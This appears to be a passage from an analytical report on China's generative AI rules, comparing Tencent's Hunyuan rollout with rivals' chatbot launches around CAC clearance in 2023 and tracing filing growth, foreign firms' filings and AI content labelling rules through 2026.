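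Counting refusals would probably understate the political restriction, because a model that meets the national standard has to answer many questions about China's political system and history, and it can do so by repeating the official account. A good test would pair questions, such as one about a protest in China and one about a similar protest abroad, and check the answers for errors and omissions as well as refusals. Testers could ask the same questions through Hunyuan's API and in the Yuanbao app. If both were running the same version of the model and only the app refused a question, the likely cause would be a filter or instruction added in the app.

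## How Tencent's conduct compares with that of other firms

It is unclear from Tencent's statements why businesses got Hunyuan before ordinary users did. Dowson Tong, who heads its cloud business, talked about what companies need from AI, but he would probably have said that whatever the reason. Other Chinese firms faced the same rules in the same weeks, so their conduct is better evidence.

### What each explanation predicts

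The simplest explanation is that the law stopped Tencent from opening the chatbot to the public. If so, we would expect other firms with a finished chatbot to have also restricted it until the CAC cleared it, then opened it at once. We would also expect Tencent to have opened its own soon after clearance.

Alternatively, Tencent may have relied on the law's exemption for business customers. If so, it started selling access before it had clearance, and other firms still waiting for clearance would probably have done the same. The date of Hunyuan's filing matters most, because Tencent didn't need the exemption if it already had clearance on 7 September.

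Tencent may also have been behind its rivals, and may have served businesses first because it expected them to pay. If so, it would probably have trailed its rivals in testing as well as in release, and been slow to release a consumer product even after the law allowed one. The three explanations can overlap.

### The chatbots of August 2023

| Firm | Access before 31 August 2023 | Position on 31 August |
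|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Chatbot by invitation from 16 March | Open to everyone |
| ByteDance | Chatbot in outside testing from 17 August | Open to everyone |
| SenseTime, Zhipu AI | Chatbots in restricted testing | Open to everyone |
| Baichuan | Chatbot in restricted testing; a new model for corporate users in August | Open to everyone |
| Alibaba | Model presented in April | Filed and waiting |
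| iFlytek | Model in development | Said its filing was complete |
| Tencent | Staff testing, reported on 4 August | Clearance disputed |

Baidu's conduct fits the legal explanation well. The CAC had listed Ernie Bot's algorithm on 20 June, as KrASIA noted, yet Baidu kept the chatbot invitation-only for another ten weeks and opened it as soon as the CAC cleared the service itself. By waiting, Baidu delayed public feedback that its chief executive, Robin Li, expected would help it improve the model much faster, according to *AI-powered LLMs now open to public* (Fan, 2023).

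Jiang reported in *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public* that Baidu, SenseTime, Zhipu and Baichuan issued separate statements early on 31 August, dropping the "invite-only" or "beta testing" labels from their chatbots. The four companies are unlikely to have finished testing on the same night by chance, so they were almost certainly waiting for clearance.

ByteDance began testing its chatbot, Doubao, with outside users on 17 August, two days after the Interim Measures took effect and two weeks before clearance. People could log in with a phone number. A large enough test may count as a public service, so this was legally risky if many people joined, but ByteDance evidently thought the risk acceptable. The law therefore doesn't fully explain why Tencent was still testing Hunyuan in-house that month. Tencent may have been more cautious than ByteDance, or its chatbot may not have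 been ready.

The dates fit the second reading better. Baidu was testing with invited users in March, and Alibaba and SenseTime presented their models in April. Tencent's staff test became known only in August. Even if that test had begun a few months earlier, Tencent was well behind its rivals in showing its model to anyone outside the company.

Alibaba is the closest comparison because it is also a very large company with a cloud business and headquarters outside Beijing and Shanghai. Its cloud unit said on 31 August that it had filed for approval and was waiting to launch its chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen, to the public, so the law was clearly delaying the chatbot's release. Tencent made no comparable statement, which may mean it had no consumer product ready to announce.

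China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) gives Tongyi Qianwen's filing number, which ends in 20230901. This looks like 1 September 2023, the day after Alibaba said it was waiting. Hunyuan's number, from the same period, probably contains a date too. But the same article gives a number for Apple's service that appears to contain the date 16 June 2025, thirteen months before the CAC announced that filing. The date may therefore mark an earlier step than clearance, at least in newer numbers, so even an early September date in Hunyuan's number might not show that it had been cleared by then.

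Clearance also didn't require anyone to release a product. A source told Bloomberg that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had approval for its TaiChu service but had not yet released it.

### Selling to businesses first

Other Chinese firms also sought business customers for their AI. Bloomberg wrote that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all wanted to make AI part of their cloud platforms, since services for companies drew less government scrutiny. Baichuan, which Tencent had backed, announced a model for corporate users in August, before it was cleared. It was also seeking permission for a public chatbot at the time, so it wasn't turning to businesses simply because it couldn't reach consumers.

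Dependence on app stores gave firms another reason to prefer business customers. On 31 July 2023 the operator of a leading app store in China announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. 解 and 赵 quote its notice to developers, in which it said their apps lacked licences required under the deep synthesis rules, including one from the industry ministry. The Interim Measures would not take effect for another two weeks. A consumer app without the required licences could therefore lose its main route to users before any regulator dealt directly with its developer. A company that sells a model through its own cloud does not need an app store to reach its customers.

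However, the removals are only modest evidence about Tencent. The apps relied on a foreign service, so the operator might have treated a Chinese model differently. Tencent could also reach the public without an app store, through WeChat mini-programs, and later did so.

Tencent's late start is therefore the best-supported explanation. It accounts for Tencent being behind its rivals in testing, and for most of the nearly nine months between the enterprise launch and the Yuanbao app. The rules did make Baidu and Alibaba wait, and may have delayed Tencent by a few weeks. The filing date is still needed to tell whether Tencent relied on the leeway the rules gave services for business customers, because the launch would have looked the same either way.

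This comparison is seriously limited because the CAC publishes completed filings but not refusals or withdrawals, and firms rarely explain a delay. If a company applied in the summer of 2023, failed the tests and turned to business customers while it fixed its model, the public record would look the same as if it had preferred business customers all along. This could have happened to Tencent without anyone outside the company and the regulator knowing.

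### From dozens of filings to more than a thousand

What the first firms waited for overnight has since become routine.

| End of | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not available |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

All the figures come from the CAC, some through press reports. The first two totals for filings are from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). Those for 2025 are from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). According to the second MLex article, local regulators registered 330 applications in 2025, which leaves 105 registered by the end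 of 2024. The June 2026 totals are from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the latest are from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

Registrations are now growing much faster than filings. Companies completed 120 filings in May and June 2026, 124 in July and August, and 133 in September and October, while registrations rose from 68 to 133 to 224. More and more firms are building on a model that another company has filed.

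Foreign companies joined the filing process late. In November 2025 Mercedes-Benz completed the first filing by a foreign firm in Beijing, for a voice assistant in its electric CLA, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). The same week, the Shanghai authorities named Tesla's customer-service chatbot and Volvo's assistant as the first large models from foreign companies to launch in China, according to MLex's *Tesla, Volvo in China's Shanghai roll out AI chatbots after registration* (2025).

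"Foreign" needs some qualification here. The trade site All About Industries points out that Volvo is mostly Chinese-owned and that the technology in the carmakers' assistants comes from ByteDance and DeepSeek. Mercedes-Benz uses ByteDance's Skylark, the model behind Doubao. These cases show that a foreign brand can complete the procedure with a Chinese model inside its product, but not whether the CAC would clear a foreign company's own general-purpose chatbot.

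It is also unclear why Mercedes-Benz needed a national filing rather than a local registration. The company may have adapted Skylark enough for officials to treat the result as a new model.

Apple took longer and, as with Tencent, clearance came well before the full product. On 15 July 2026, the CAC announced that seven AI services running on phones, including Apple Intelligence, had completed filing (Zhang, 2026, *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案*). Apple would reportedly work with Baidu and Alibaba (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). In mid-October, Tim Cook, by then Apple's executive chairman, said a test version would follow later that month, without the AI-powered Siri.

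### Labels on AI-made content

In March 2025 the CAC and three other authorities issued rules on labelling AI-made content, which took effect for all the same companies at once on 1 September. Services that generate content must mark it with visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Users must declare AI-made material when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or alter the labels.

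Tencent acted on time, as did its peers. The law firm Linklaters (2025) listed Tencent, Douyin, RedNote, Weibo and DeepSeek among the companies that had published statements on what they and their users would do. Most of Tencent's version passes the legal duty on to users. The Decoder's *WeChat rolls out AI labeling rules in China* reports that anyone who shares AI-generated videos or public posts on WeChat must say so, and that WeChat may add visible or invisible labels of its own. Users may not remove, tamper with or hide the labels, according to Engadget's *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material*.

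Other firms made changes similar to Tencent's, according to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). ByteDance's video app Douyin said it would look for undeclared AI material and label it as suspected AI content. Zhipu's chatbot added a disclaimer to any text users copied from it, and SenseTime gave its partners tools for adding labels to their own products.

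Bird & Bird's *China TMT* noted that regulators were pursuing missing visible and hidden labels by the end of 2025. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign whose targets included unfiled models and poor labelling. By early July it had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products. The CAC also reported that Huawei's app store now checks generative AI apps for both filing and labels. In 2023 an app store operator carried out a one-off purge, but such checks are now routine and the labelling rules partly require them.

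In September 2026 the CAC praised Tencent and nine other platforms for better detection of forbidden content, and credited Yuanbao, Doubao, Qwen and Ernie Bot with stricter labelling. In the same statement it described six kinds of abuse by individual accounts, including faked disaster footage and impersonations of public figures, and listed WeChat and Douyin accounts under all six. The statement is the regulator's own account of its campaign, so it is not independent evidence that the labels work.

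### Cheaper, or only more familiar

Hundreds of applications now use registration, which is less demanding than a full filing, and this is the best evidence that compliance has become easier. Companies that still need a full filing can prepare for a published test, which applicants in August 2023 could not do.

Controlling content may also take less work than the legal texts suggest. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) put 2,303 questions, including 203 they wrote on constitutional matters, to 20 models. Models from outside China also complied to a high degree, and the main differences seemed to be in areas close to ideology. If that is right, ordinary safety training already meets much of what Chinese law requires, and the extra work is mostly on political content. But the questions were in standard Chinese, so the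 models might do worse with slang or coded wording.

The growth in numbers is weaker evidence of lower costs than it appears. Registrations rose sharply just after the CAC began pursuing firms that had neither filed nor registered, so fear of removal could explain the rise equally well. Full filings have stayed between 120 and 133 every two months since May 2026. They would probably have risen faster if each had become much cheaper, although limited staff at the CAC could be holding the number down.

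Companies must now also include labelling material in their filing papers and show users the name and number of the filed or registered model behind a service. The industry ministry's licence record for Apple's new folding phone had to include Apple's filing number. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026) describes how Apple then had to return to regulators for other devices. Apple found this slow, even though it is a large, experienced company with Chinese partners.

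Firms don't seem to have published what a filing costs them, so neither view can be tested directly. Compliance has probably become cheaper for firms that build on other companies' models, while suppliers such as Tencent have mostly just become used to it. Suppliers do get something in return, since the developers of registered applications are customers for their filed models.
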